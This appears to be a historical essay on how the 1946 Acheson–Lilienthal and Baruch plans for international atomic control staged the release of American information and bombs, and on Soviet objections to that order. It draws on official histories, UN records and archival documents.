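An Authority that learned everything late might have failed in this way. It would have had to ask American engineers whether a suspicious building was a separation plant. Able scientists would have had little reason to leave good laboratories to join it while the interesting work was still secret, and without them it would have had trouble showing that it was ready for the next stage. The Board did not estimate how long a delay would do this damage, so American officials had a figure only for the risk of early disclosure, which might shorten their lead by up to a year.

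### How the stages got into the report

Almost none of this was in the draft that the Board first showed the Acheson committee, ten days before the final version went to Byrnes. Wu reconstructs the dispute from *The New World*, the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, and from a book by Joseph Lieberman. In the first draft, the Board said only this about timing: a survey of raw materials had to come first. Conant had mentioned the need for transitional stages earlier, but the Board saw its main task as designing a workable system and paid little attention to the transition to it.

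The committee embraced the plan warmly, according to OSTI's *International Control*. But Bush, Conant and Groves pressed for stages, and Acheson supported them.

Bush argued that giving up the American atomic monopoly in a single step would leave the Soviet Union in the stronger military position. The United States was sending its soldiers home so fast that nearly seven million had left the Army by April 1946, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. The bomb had become the main source of American military power.

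Acheson saw the transition as a test of other nations' intentions. If everyone was "playing pool" in the first phase, the organisation could move to the next, and if that phase revealed bad faith, it would go no further. He also expected crises with the Soviet Union, some unrelated to atomic energy, any of which might wreck the plan halfway. He did not want the United States to have given up its lead by then. Groves wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

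Conant shared Acheson's view that even the finished system would be mainly a "warning device". It could not stop a country from seizing one of the Authority's plants, but it would make the seizure obvious. The Board estimated that the country would then need about a year to produce enough bombs to pose a significant threat, and other nations could use that year to respond. Because the committee expected little more than a warning from the completed system, it wanted the United States to be as well prepared as possible in case the system broke down before it was complete.

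These reasons do not all support the same schedule. Bush's argument justifies keeping the bombs until late in the transition, but it has little bearing on reactor theory, which has no deterrent value. Acheson's test matters most for knowledge, because the United States could postpone handing over a plant if a stage went badly but could not take back what it had already explained. Bush also thought that clear stages would help make the plan acceptable. Wu suggests he may have meant that other nations would trust the American promise more if they knew when it was due. Bush and Acheson would both have left the fine details to the American negotiator.

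Lilienthal questioned whether either group was competent to set the stages, and his colleagues on the Board were unhappy about trying. They had no illusions about the Soviet Union and agreed that the change had to come in orderly steps, but they thought putting the steps in writing was bad tactics. Their draft assumed Soviet good faith and let the stages emerge from the negotiations. A schedule written in Washington would imply distrust of other nations and give the plan what Hewlett and Anderson call "a made-in-America stamp". They gave in partly because they expected someone else to write the section if they refused.

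As a compromise, the two groups agreed that the Board would discuss stages only in a "speculative way", to give the report "the ring of reasonableness". The Board therefore explained which limits any schedule would have to respect, but set no dates and left the rest to negotiation. It described three broad categories of information: some to be disclosed for the early UN meetings, more "some years hence" when the Authority was ready to start operations, and the rest, such as weapons research, later still. The more definite American timetable, with four points, comes from the committee's letter, which the State Department printed at the front of the report, before the Board's description of the Authority.

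Leaving the stages out would probably have gained the Board little. The Soviet Union had already accepted the sentence on separate stages at Moscow and again in the General Assembly, and foreign delegates would soon have asked when the United States meant to give up its bombs. The Board's argument about authorship was stronger. If delegates from several countries had drafted the timetable together, it might have looked less like a list of American conditions, even with the same steps. Byrnes tried to keep some room for this by writing in his foreword to the official edition that the government was publishing the document "not as a statement of policy" but as a basis for discussion.

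### The assurance that the United States would stay ahead

The Board did answer Groves about a double-cross. It wrote that if the plan broke down at any time during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with ...", and it repeated the assurance near the end of the section. It was counting on the plants still on American soil, and wrote openly that Americans could take them over and prepare for atomic war. Once the plan was complete, any country that seized a plant would start without bombs and need about a year to become dangerous, but if the plan broke down halfway through, the United States might still have bombs ready to use.

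The Board was writing for American officials. The report went to the State Department in secret, leaked quickly, and was then officially published, according to Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Liminal 1946* (2013). A department press release at Atomic Archive dates the publication to 28 March. From then on, foreign governments could read the Board's assurance too.

The American journalist I. F. Stone saw the difficulty within weeks and wrote about it in *The Nation* on 13 April. D. F. Fleming quotes the article in *January 1946–July 1949*, a chapter of his history of the Cold War. Stone thought that "the whole fight may be lost" over the timing of the disclosures. He complained that the report called for "an immediate quid for a distant quo", and he singled out its sentence about a favourable position as likely to alarm foreign opinion.

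A foreign official could conclude from that sentence that the United States had less to fear from a breakdown than anyone else, because it would be ahead at any stage, and could therefore threaten one at less risk. He might well wonder why a country with that protection would hurry towards the last stage. The Board intended something close to the opposite, since it wanted to persuade Americans that they could safely share what they knew. Cutting the sentence would have done little to prevent such suspicions, because everyone knew where the plants were.

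Stone was predicting how foreigners would react, and the sentence did not put off all of them. Fleming notes that the Atomic Scientists Committee of Great Britain approved the report. Smith cabled from Moscow on 28 April that, as far as his embassy knew, nobody there had published the report, described it or even mentioned it in public. Only a very small circle could have known of it.

Smith expected the Soviet government to disapprove whatever the wording. He thought it wanted full technical data on atomic explosives and complete freedom to use the data, and was probably confident that it could wait until it had its own bomb. This was an embassy's guess about motives, and he did not rule out that Moscow might reluctantly accept something more moderate if its national interests required it. The Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International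 Control of Atomic Energy* partly support his view. They show that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the Soviet position at the United Nations without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The Board's tactless sentence probably changed few minds in the Kremlin, where officials could read in Acheson's letter that the American government would decide for itself when to stop making bombs.

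## The conditions for disclosure in the Baruch Plan and in American law

Three months after Acheson's letter, Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that the United States would stop making bombs once an adequate system of control was working and punishments for breaking its rules were in place. He tied the release of information to other conditions, and in August Congress added another. Each condition was an event or finding that had to come before the next stage could begin.

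Some conditions for disclosure are easy to check, such as whether a government has ratified a treaty. But whether control is "effective" is a judgement, and a government that dislikes the consequences can dispute it. Baruch mostly made the early disclosures depend on events, and the most valuable American concessions depend on judgements.

### Points 12 and 13 of Baruch's speech

Baruch ended his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive reproduces, with fourteen numbered points. In point 12, he said that control would have to come into force in stages, because the Authority would need time to become effective after nations adopted its charter. The charter should either fix the stages or set out another way of moving from one to the next.

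Like the Board, Baruch left open whether the transition would follow a fixed timetable or a procedure. But he wanted the charter to contain the rules for the whole transition, so governments would have to agree on how to reach the last stage before the first could begin.

Baruch also said that the General Assembly had contemplated these stages in its resolution of January 1946. This was the wider, American reading of the Assembly's sentence on stages. At a meeting in August, recorded in the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), Admiral Turner recalled that Senator Vandenberg had insisted on a clarification when he saw the resolution. Byrnes then stated that the Authority itself would be established in stages, arranged to keep a balance of security among the participating nations. His statement reassured the Senate but did not bind any other government.

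In point 13, Baruch said that during the negotiations the United States would supply the information "essential to a reasonable understanding of the proposals which it advocates". The Board had wanted more, including enough information to weigh alternatives. Under Baruch's wording, a delegate had no claim to the information he would need to work out a rival scheme.

Any further disclosure had to wait for "effective ratification of the treaty". Once the Authority existed, the United States would join other nations in giving it the information essential to its functions. At each later stage, the United States would hand over as much control of its own atomic activities as that stage required.

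Baruch kept the order of the Acheson committee's first two disclosures but replaced the committee's descriptions of their contents with a test of need. The Board had also used such a test, but its version required members to tell the Authority everything they knew about a field. Baruch promised only "essential" information and did not say who would decide what was essential. If the United States was to decide, the Board's minimum rate of disclosure was no longer much of a commitment.

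Ratification also gave several parties the power to prevent disclosure. The American Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so just over a third of the senators could have blocked it. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the first of its three reports, later recommended that the system start only when every member necessary to its success had ratified. The Soviet Union was plainly necessary, so it could have kept the process at the first disclosure by not ratifying.

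### When bomb production would stop

Baruch stated his most important condition before the numbered points in his speech. Nations first had to agree on an adequate system of control, put it "into effective operation" and set up "condign punishments" (punishments that fit the offence). Then the manufacture of bombs would stop, nations would dispose of existing bombs under the terms of the treaty, and the Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

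The Acheson committee had said only that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage. Baruch improved on this by giving other governments a definite condition to work towards, but he placed it near the end of the process and added punishments to it.

Baruch was less clear about when know-how would be released. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report would have released it when the Authority was ready for industrial production, whereas Baruch listed it among the results of a control system that was already working. Taken literally, this is circular, because the Authority was supposed to control dangerous plants by running them, and its engineers could not run a separation plant before they knew how. Baruch probably meant that the Authority would already have received the information under point 13 by the time control was complete. His wording, that the Authority "shall be in possession"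 of the information, allows this reading, and the rest of the plan makes little sense otherwise. But foreign governments could not have learned from the speech when the Hanford engineers would start teaching.

| Trigger | What would follow | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations begin | Information needed to understand the American proposals | The United States, in practice |
| Governments ratify the treaty | Further disclosure becomes possible | Each government, by its own procedures |
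| The Authority exists | Information essential to its functions | Not stated |
| Each later stage arrives | Transfer of national atomic activities, as far as the stage requires | The charter would have to say |
| Control is in effective operation, with punishments set up | Bomb manufacture stops, existing bombs go, and the Authority has full know-how | Not stated |

Baruch was also unclear about what would happen to the bombs. Near the start of the speech he said that the United States was ready to "proscribe and destroy this instrument" if the world joined in a pact. In the later passage he said only that nations would dispose of the bombs as the treaty provided. At the August meeting Turner told Baruch's delegation that the United States had not definitely committed itself to destroying its stock, and that the public's belief that it had done so might be dangerous.

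The delegation had not decided whether any bombs should exist anywhere. John Hancock, one of Baruch's associates, said their thinking on the question had "not completely jelled." General George Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council to call on. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another of Baruch's associates, doubted that other nations would accept that. He suggested that the bombs might also be handled in stages, held first in American trusteeship, then by a United Nations force, and finally destroyed. General Cabell proposed distributing bomb components among several powers so that no nation could use them alone. Others objected that a great power could then veto the bombs' use, and that the delay in assembling them would defeat their purpose.

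Baruch came close to adding a much larger condition. He said that before a country gave up "any winning weapons", it needed a guarantee of safety against the illegal use of other weapons, including biological weapons and gas, and perhaps against war itself. Requiring this guarantee first would have postponed American disarmament indefinitely, but his delegation and its military advisers did not treat it as a requirement. In August, Generals Ridgway, Kenney and Groves all opposed widening the talks to other weapons, and Hancock pointed out that nobody knew how to control biological warfare effectively.

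Truman set a very high standard too. In July he wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* cites the remark to explain why Truman found Gromyko's proposals unacceptable. But Truman had already acknowledged in the Agreed Declaration that no safeguards could make him sure, and Baruch had read that passage aloud in June. An official who applied Truman's letter strictly would never have found control effective enough. The Acheson committee's standard was easier to meet because it required only reliable warning and an American advantage if the plan collapsed.

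### Penalties and warning time

Baruch's main addition to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report was punishment for violations. He listed five offences: possessing or using a bomb illegally, possessing or separating bomb material illegally, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without a licence or in breach of one. He did not specify the penalties, which nations could make as serious as they wished, but he suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg.

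Baruch wanted to remove the Security Council veto only on atomic matters. With the veto in place, any of the five permanent members could break the treaty and then block its own punishment, or an ally's. According to American Foreign Relations, Truman had also concluded that the veto made the Council powerless against a Soviet violation. He believed that the United States could have prevented the Second World War if Stimson, then Secretary of State, had been able to threaten force when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931.

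Baruch justified the change by arguing that time would be short. He thought another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch. But once nations generally knew the basic information and the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. By this reasoning, the plan would shorten the warning time by spreading both knowledge and plants.

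The Board estimated that it would take about a year to produce enough bombs to pose a significant threat. Baruch's twelve months was the time needed to produce one bomb, and he added that presumably no nation would start a war with only one. His ordinary case was therefore no more alarming than the Board's, and perhaps less. They disagreed about secret preparation. A government that had already built the workshops and trained people to use them could start making bombs as soon as it had the plant.

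The warning time would also depend on what the government seized. The UN commission's Scientific and Technical Committee considered stocks of concentrated nuclear fuel the most dangerous target, because a small plant could turn them into weapons very quickly. Plants that produced the fuel came next. Captured mines would be useful only to someone who already had such a plant. The committee thought that spreading stocks widely and keeping them small would reduce the danger. Designing the system this way could therefore lengthen the warning time without any change to the veto.

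A short warning is a good reason to decide in advance how to respond, since governments may not have months to debate it. It is a weaker argument against the veto, because a veto blocks the Council no matter how much time there is to act. The stronger argument was that the veto was unfair, since a treaty that could punish Belgium but not the Soviet Union or the United States would not reassure anyone who feared those two countries.

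Removing the veto would have made collective action lawful and warned potential violators in advance, but it would not have supplied the armed forces. Punishing a great power would probably have meant war, whatever the Security Council's voting rules. Other governments could also act without the Council. The UN commission noted in its first report that a grave enough violation might give rise to the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, which no veto can suspend.

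Baruch made punishments for violations one of the conditions for ending bomb production, so a dispute over the veto could delay the American concessions even if inspection worked perfectly.

The wording on the veto became stricter as the year went on. In *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, Gromyko (1946) sent Moscow the draft recommendations that Baruch had submitted on 5 December. Under that draft, the permanent members would have agreed not to use their veto to shield a violator. The final report allowed no legal right, "by 'veto' or otherwise", that could protect one. It also included a Mexican amendment that barred governments from using a veto to obstruct the Authority's ordinary work or its inspections. The working committee that prepared the text had not agreed on either provision and sent both to the full commission as disputed points.

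### Who would declare a stage complete

In July the American delegation submitted three memoranda that added detail to the plan. They covered the contents of the treaty, the Authority's functions and powers, and its relations with the organs of the United Nations. None was devoted to the transition, and by late August the delegation still had not agreed on who should certify that a stage was over.

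At the August meeting, Ridgway said he understood that the United States would give up its bombs only after all nations had proved their good faith through every stage. Hancock replied that the United States could not expect to make that decision alone. He thought the treaty would probably leave the decision to the Authority, and would in any case have to define the conditions very specifically and name who would decide that nations had met them.

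Kenney suggested the Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members. It reported to the Security Council, so the arrangement would have "the merit of retaining the veto". Eberstadt thought this a very good idea, at least for some conditions. Two months earlier Baruch had said publicly that no veto should protect a violator, but he was speaking only about punishment, so Kenney's idea did not strictly contradict him. Under it, the United States could have vetoed the start of any stage that required it to give something up, while keeping the rights it needed against a violator. The Soviet Union would have had the same power to delay, but in the early years it had fewer plants and no bombs to withhold.

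Groves raised practical difficulties. Only the Authority's own people would understand many of the technical questions, so the Military Staff Committee would probably have to take their testimony as its first evidence. The stages would also have to overlap to avoid undue delay, which would make it harder to say when one had ended. Even so, he calculated that the transition would take at least five years. If a treaty had come into force at the start of 1947, the last stage would have arrived in 1952 at the earliest, more than two years after the first Soviet test.

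Hancock expected to need specific proposals on stages within three or four weeks. In December the first report still said only that the treaty should contain a schedule, but it did give the UN commission the job of supervising the transition and deciding when one stage was complete and the next should begin. Gromyko's telegram shows that this rule, too, came from Baruch's draft.

Under its rules of procedure, the commission decided by a majority of its members, so seven votes out of twelve could start a stage or hold it back. The Soviet Union could rely only on Poland. The United States could in theory lose such a vote, but the commission had just approved its plan with no votes against, a result that Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The risk to the United States would come later, because six of the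 commission's seats belonged to states elected to the Security Council for short terms. Nobody could know which states would hold those seats in 1952, when a majority might vote to bring the last American bombs under the treaty.

The rule also left the Security Council's role uncertain. The commission was accountable to the Council in matters affecting security, which surely included the end of American bomb production. The first report banned the veto from the Authority's work but did not say whether it applied to the commission's findings on stages. If those findings needed the Council's approval, either Washington or Moscow could stop the transition at any point. Otherwise, seven governments could oblige the United States to disarm, or let it keep its bombs while everyone else submitted to inspection.

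The commission never resolved this. According to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949), the third report, in May 1948, included a summary of the majority plan that the French delegation had presented, but by then the members had reached an impasse. Wu describes the commission's treatment of the transition as inconclusive. When the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn, it approved the recommendations of the first report. The rule of December 1946 therefore remained official, although it only established who would decide and gave them no schedule to apply.

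### The Atomic Energy Act as a second lock

While the diplomats argued, Congress was writing a law on atomic energy. Truman (1946) had told Senator McMahon in February that the new American agency should be able to carry out international agreements at once, including agreements on sharing information. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August, created a civilian American Atomic Energy Commission, separate from the United Nations body of almost the same name. According to a history of the agency in ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents, Baruch's proposals influenced the Act.

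Section 10 of the Act, which governed information, prohibited exchanges with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards against destructive use were in place. The condition echoes the Agreed Declaration, but the Declaration had left open who would decide that the safeguards were effective, and Congress now gave that decision to itself.

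The Act also created a category of "restricted data", which covered information on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material for power. The agency could release an item if it decided that publication would not harm the country's defence and security. Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Ambassador Smith had feared in April that an American scientist might talk too freely to a foreign delegate, and the Act now gave scientists a personal reason to be careful.

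Under section 8, a treaty approved by the Senate, or an international agreement approved by Congress, would override any part of the Act that conflicted with it. If a treaty had obliged the United States to deliver reactor know-how by a certain date, ratification would also have overridden the prohibition in section 10. A treaty that left the dates to later negotiation, or promised only "essential" information, might not have done so, because opponents could have argued that nothing in it conflicted with section 10. If that argument had succeeded, Congress would have had to find that safeguards were already effective before the Authority could receive the industrial knowledge it needed to make them effective. Precise drafting, which the Board had thought tactless, would have protected other countries from this outcome.

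The Act allowed less disclosure before any treaty. The government could still publish whatever it was willing to declassify for everyone, and the Act encouraged the spread of scientific information that did not endanger security. But the government could not offer the negotiators a confidential exchange on industrial processes.

The law affected Britain and Canada most, because they had been partners in the wartime project and section 10 made no exception for them. American Foreign Relations recounts that Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed during the war to divide the ore of the Belgian Congo equally and to use atomic weapons only with each other's consent. By mid-1947 the United States wanted more than half of the ore and an end to the requirement for British consent. Britain agreed to both in December 1947 in return for a promise of technical help with peaceful uses of atomic energy.

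Congress had not declared any safeguards effective by then, so American officials had to fit this help within the Act. The exchange nevertheless shows that the executive could find something to share when it badly wanted ore. Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The Act had slowed the British work, and it came too late to stop Soviet spies from copying the American design.

### What the United States disclosed in 1946

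The United States carried out only the first of its planned disclosures. On the day of his speech Baruch offered the delegates the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and a Senate committee's pamphlet on the essential facts of atomic energy. His office also began issuing a series of technical volumes. The United States Representative's *The international control of atomic energy* (1946) collects the first six in 195 pages:

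| Date in 1946 | Subject |
|---|---|
| 14 June | Background information |
| 10 July | Beneficial uses of atomic energy |
| 15 August | Bibliography and check list |
| 5 September | Nuclear power |
| 23 September | Medical uses |
| 14 October | Technological control of atomic energy activities |

A seventh volume, dated 15 December, appeared in the State Department's *International control of atomic energy* (1947). Tolman wrote the preface to the first six, according to the record of the department's collected edition. He was by then advising Baruch's delegation, and his committee had drawn up the three classes of secrets, so he knew the limits on disclosure better than almost anyone. Another early release began in April, when Groves, after consulting the State Department, assembled leading Manhattan Project scientists to examine how much safety denaturing offered. The department published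 a statement on their findings, which Atomic Archive reproduces. Baruch told the delegates in June that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

Another of the commission's committees had asked the Scientific and Technical Committee whether effective control was possible. To answer, the committee used the April statement, the first two volumes, the Smyth Report and articles in scientific journals. All its information was public. The Board had expected delegates to need about a third of the items in Class Two, so if any of those reached the committee, the Americans had already declassified them for everyone. An appendix on the size of the American project is fairly representative of the material. It took its figures for the gaseous diffusion plant, $545 million and 25,000 construction workers at the peak, from an engineering magazine and Senate hearings.

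The committee's members could not repeat the American experiments, and they noted that many of the published statements lacked the usual description of how scientists had obtained the results. They instead checked whether the information fitted the nuclear physics widely known before the war. It did, and they saw no scientific reason to doubt that it was essentially accurate. This test could not detect omissions. The committee acknowledged that somebody might have made a major discovery and kept it secret, though it thought a discovery that would upset its analysis improbable.

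The committee found no basis in the available facts "for supposing that effective control is not technologically feasible". It did not recommend a particular system, and it left political feasibility to others. Published science was enough for this cautious finding because the committee only had to trace the route from ore to bomb and identify where inspectors might be placed.

Designing the safeguards required more detail, so in the autumn the commission's Committee 2 heard technical experts brought by the American, British and Canadian delegations, who described the main steps from raw material to concentrated fuel. The American volume on technological control arrived on 14 October, twelve days after the scientists had reported that control was feasible.

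## Soviet objections to the order of the stages

When the Security Council took up the commission's first report in February 1947, Gromyko said that the American plan would give one country a monopoly, put off the ban on bombs indefinitely and take decisions on punishment out of the great powers' hands. Three days later, *Atomic Weapons* (1947), in New Zealand's Evening Star, summarized the dispute fairly. The Soviet Union wanted to scrap the bomb first and set up a control system afterwards, and the United States wanted the reverse.

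### The case for banning the bomb first

The UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947) contains the full text of Gromyko's speech of 14 February. Gromyko said that nobody had objected to a ban on atomic weapons since he proposed one in June 1946, but that the United States and some other countries would not sign it until governments had adopted the American proposals in full and worked out a complete system of control. He argued that this would take time even if the talks went well, so the ban was "postponed for an indefinite period of time", and that the commission had already lost eight months.

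Meanwhile the United States kept making bombs. Gromyko said that some people, whom he did not name, wanted this to continue until other governments gave in, which made bomb production "a certain kind of lever" for political pressure. The Soviet Union also argued, according to Atomic Archive, that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce other nations into accepting its plan.

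He also argued on moral grounds that civilised nations, which had already agreed to outlaw poison gas and germ warfare, should find it even easier to outlaw the atomic bomb, a weapon for attacking cities. Signing a ban, he said, would also strengthen trust between governments and help them agree on control.

Much of the Soviet objection was sound. Groves privately expected the transition to take at least five years, and neither Baruch nor the commission had set a date or a measurable test for the end of bomb production, so "indefinite" was accurate. The claim that a ban would make control easier is weaker. Once the United States had given up its bombs, the Soviet Union would have had what it was asking for and less reason to admit inspectors. The American order had a similar problem, because once inspectors were in Soviet mines, the United States would have had less reason to give up its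 bombs quickly.

The comparison with gas did not help Gromyko's case much either. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but let governments make and store it, and Italy used gas in Ethiopia ten years later. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, had cited older bans that failed when the commission debated the Soviet proposal in July 1946. *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report of that debate, mentions the bans on poisoning wells and on certain explosive projectiles.

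Gromyko also made a legal argument. The General Assembly had called for urgent action against atomic weapons on 14 December 1946, and he said that waiting for a detailed control system would delay what it had ordered. The Soviets were partly responsible for this urgency. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Molotov had pressed for stronger wording and got most of what he proposed. But the paragraph Gromyko quoted called for the ban to be included in one or more conventions creating a system of control and inspection, so although it made the ban urgent, it did not put the ban ahead of control.

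Warren Austin, who had replaced Baruch as the American spokesman, read the same paragraph back to the Council. He then read the commission's finding that a single system had to deal with both peaceful and military production because they overlap, and that a treaty banning the bomb, "if standing alone, would fail" to protect countries that obeyed it. The Wilson Center (1946) translation shows that this finding was already in Baruch's draft of 5 December. Austin said the other members' willingness to outlaw the bomb was not in question. He wanted to know whether the Soviet Union would accept controls whose enforcement did not depend solely on the Security Council.

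By then Gromyko had softened his position a little. In June 1946, according to OSTI, he had wanted governments to consider control measures only after the ban was in force. In February 1947 he said that work on control could and should continue while governments concluded the ban. Three weeks later he sounded stricter again. According to a press report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he demanded in a speech on 5 March that the United States destroy its stocks and stop production before an international treaty could be signed. Since his draft treaty gave countries three months after it took effect to destroy their stocks, the report may be referring to a later treaty on control.

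### The charges of monopoly and majority rule

Gromyko called the American proposals one-sided and said they were meant to keep atomic production in the hands of one country. He also called this aim an illusion, because no country could keep such a monopoly forever. Molotov had made the same charge before the General Assembly in October 1946 and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

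The charge was fair for the transition, when the United States would have been the only country with bombs and the only one lawfully making more. It was wrong about the plan's intended end, because by then the United States would have given up Hanford, Oak Ridge and its bombs to the new system.

The Soviet Union also doubted that an international body would be independent of the United States. In February Gromyko complained that the plan would give the Authority the right to own and manage plants without any real possibility of exercising its powers. In his March speech he said that under international management countries would end up splitting the profits according to the shares they held, and that unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. This objection to giving the Authority too much power is in tension with his earlier complaint that it would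 have too little.

On voting, the two sides were closer than their speeches suggest. Gromyko agreed that violators had to be punished and that the control body could decide some inspection matters by majority, but he insisted on keeping the veto when the Security Council voted on sanctions. He argued that removing it would assume from the start that the great powers were the likeliest violators and would sow suspicion among them. Few other countries could build a bomb, so the great powers were the likeliest violators, but a government that expected to be outvoted had reason to resent a rule written with it in mind.

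The UN Atomic Energy Commission's vote on whether a stage was complete mattered more for the stages, but Gromyko did not mention it on 14 February. He did complain that the Americans wanted to place control "within the framework of the United Nations" when the Assembly had said the Security Council. If the Council had also been in charge of the transition, the United States could have used its veto to delay giving up its bombs. The Soviet Union would have been safe from that only if the bombs were given up first, as Gromyko was proposing.

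### What each side would have given up, stage by stage

I. F. Stone had complained in April 1946 that other nations had to give something up at once in return for a distant American concession. The Soviet complaint about the bombs suggests a similar claim, that Soviet concessions came first and American ones last. The table tests that claim by combining the Acheson committee's letter, the Board's order of work and Baruch's conditions. The order of the last two rows is partly reconstructed, because the Americans never fixed it.

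| Stage | The Soviet Union gives up | The United States gives up | The United States still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | Nothing | The theory needed to judge the proposals | Most other science, know-how, ore, plants, bombs |
| Ratification and founding of the Authority | Its veto over atomic punishments and its right to keep inspectors out | The same veto and the same right, and most of the remaining science | Know-how, ore, plants, bombs |
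| Ore survey and control of mines | Secrecy about its territory, and fresh uranium for a bomb of its own | Its ore and its hold on foreign ore, with what it knows about finding and mining uranium | Production know-how, plants, bombs |
| Industrial production | Any reactors or separation plants it has built | Hanford, Oak Ridge and the know-how to run them | Los Alamos, bomb design, bombs |
| Explosives research, with control in effective operation | Any weapons research | Los Alamos, bomb design, the right to make bombs, and existing bombs as the treaty provides | Its people's experience |

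The claim is wrong about information, because only the United States would have given anything up at the opening stage. It could not have taken back the theory it had disclosed if the Soviet Union had then refused to ratify.

The order of the stages would have left the United States with a military advantage. The Soviet programme was short of uranium, so an Authority that controlled the mines could have stopped it before it produced a bomb. The United States would still have had its bombs, and its plants could have made more from the uranium already in them. The United States would also have given up more ore than any other country, since it and Britain controlled nearly all of the known supply, but it had already turned some of that ore into weapons.

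Opening territory to foreigners would have taken much more secrecy from the Soviet Union than from the United States. The same rule applied to both, and according to a United Nations record, a speaker defending the majority plan in the General Assembly in 1949 said that all countries would be treated exactly alike. But foreigners could already travel widely in the United States and read about its industry in the newspapers. The Soviet government had closed most of its country to them, which hid how badly the war had damaged it. Geologists looking for uranium in the Urals would have seen railways, factories and perhaps military sites. If the plan had then broken down, the United States would have kept this information and had the bombers to use it. What the ore surveys revealed would therefore have been as hard to take back as the theory the United States disclosed.

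Gromyko did not make the argument this way on 14 February. He did not mention ore and discussed only the ban, where the contrast was simplest. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would have guaranteed to eliminate its whole stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. This overstates the American promise, since Baruch's delegation had not settled what would happen to the bombs. Even in this account, the United States would have made its concession only after every other country had made its own.

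The United States replied that its bombs were its only protection if control failed. The Soviet Union had kept a larger army, so if the United States destroyed its bombs and then discovered a secret Soviet plant, it would have to rebuild its arsenal while facing that army and possibly a Soviet bomb. Only the United States had bombs to give up, so any schedule that let it keep them until control was working would put the largest American concession last.

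Deterring a violator is a good reason to keep some bombs until the end, but a weaker reason to keep making more during the transition, the practice Gromyko attacked most sharply. A stock large enough to deter a violator in 1947 would still have done so after the United States stopped adding to it, unless the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. American officials rightly did not rule that out, but few of them believed that a Soviet bomb was close.

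### The draft convention of June 1946

Gromyko's alternative was a short convention, whose text is in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986), a collection published in Moscow. Countries that joined would promise never to use atomic weapons, to forbid their production and storage, and to destroy all finished and unfinished weapons within three months of the convention taking effect. Within six months they would pass laws that severely punished violators.

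The three months for destroying bombs would have started only after the Security Council had approved the convention and half of the signatories, including all five permanent members, had ratified it. The American Senate could therefore have stopped it, as it could have stopped Baruch's treaty. But if every necessary government had ratified by the start of 1947, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs by the end of March. On Groves's estimate, the last stage of the American plan would have arrived in 1952 at the earliest.

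The convention did not provide for inspectors or close any plants. The United States could have gone on producing plutonium at Hanford, and the Soviet Union could have built a similar plant, as long as neither made the plutonium into weapons. Each government would have punished its own violators. After critics objected to this, Gromyko told a committee of the commission on 31 July that they had misread him and that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. According to the press report *Atomic Energy Control*, he added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that cooperation among nations was the only guarantee of control.

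Smith cabled from Moscow on 26 June that the proposal was "thoroughly disingenuous". He thought it would win the Soviet Union the moral leadership on atomic energy while obscuring the basic issue of inspection. He suggested that the United States regain the initiative by offering to discuss the control of all weapons of war. Whatever Gromyko's motives, the majority was right to object that a country obeying his convention would have had no way of knowing whether others did. The Soviet Union was also much harder to observe from outside than the United States.

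### The control proposals of June 1947

Dmitri Skobeltsyn, the Soviet delegation's scientific adviser, thought its position was weak. On 12 October 1946 he wrote to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. The position changed within weeks, according to the Wilson Center documents. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out control, and he asked for permission to add a point on permanent control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later.

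On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union gave the details of its proposal. An International Control Commission under the Security Council would have the same member states as the UN Atomic Energy Commission and its own international inspectors. The inspectors would periodically visit mines and plants, examine records, weigh and analyse materials, and check stocks. They could also carry out special inspections if they suspected a violation of the ban. Nations would keep their plants, and the control commission could only make recommendations to governments and to the Security Council.

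In the text that Potyarkin and Kortunov reproduce, control would begin "simultaneously over all enterprises", from mines to atomic power. Inspectors would therefore enter Hanford and Oak Ridge at the same time as Soviet mines, instead of years later. This addressed the complaint that the Soviet Union had to open its territory while the American plants remained closed. But governments were to conclude the control treaty in accordance with the treaty banning the bomb, so the ban still came first.

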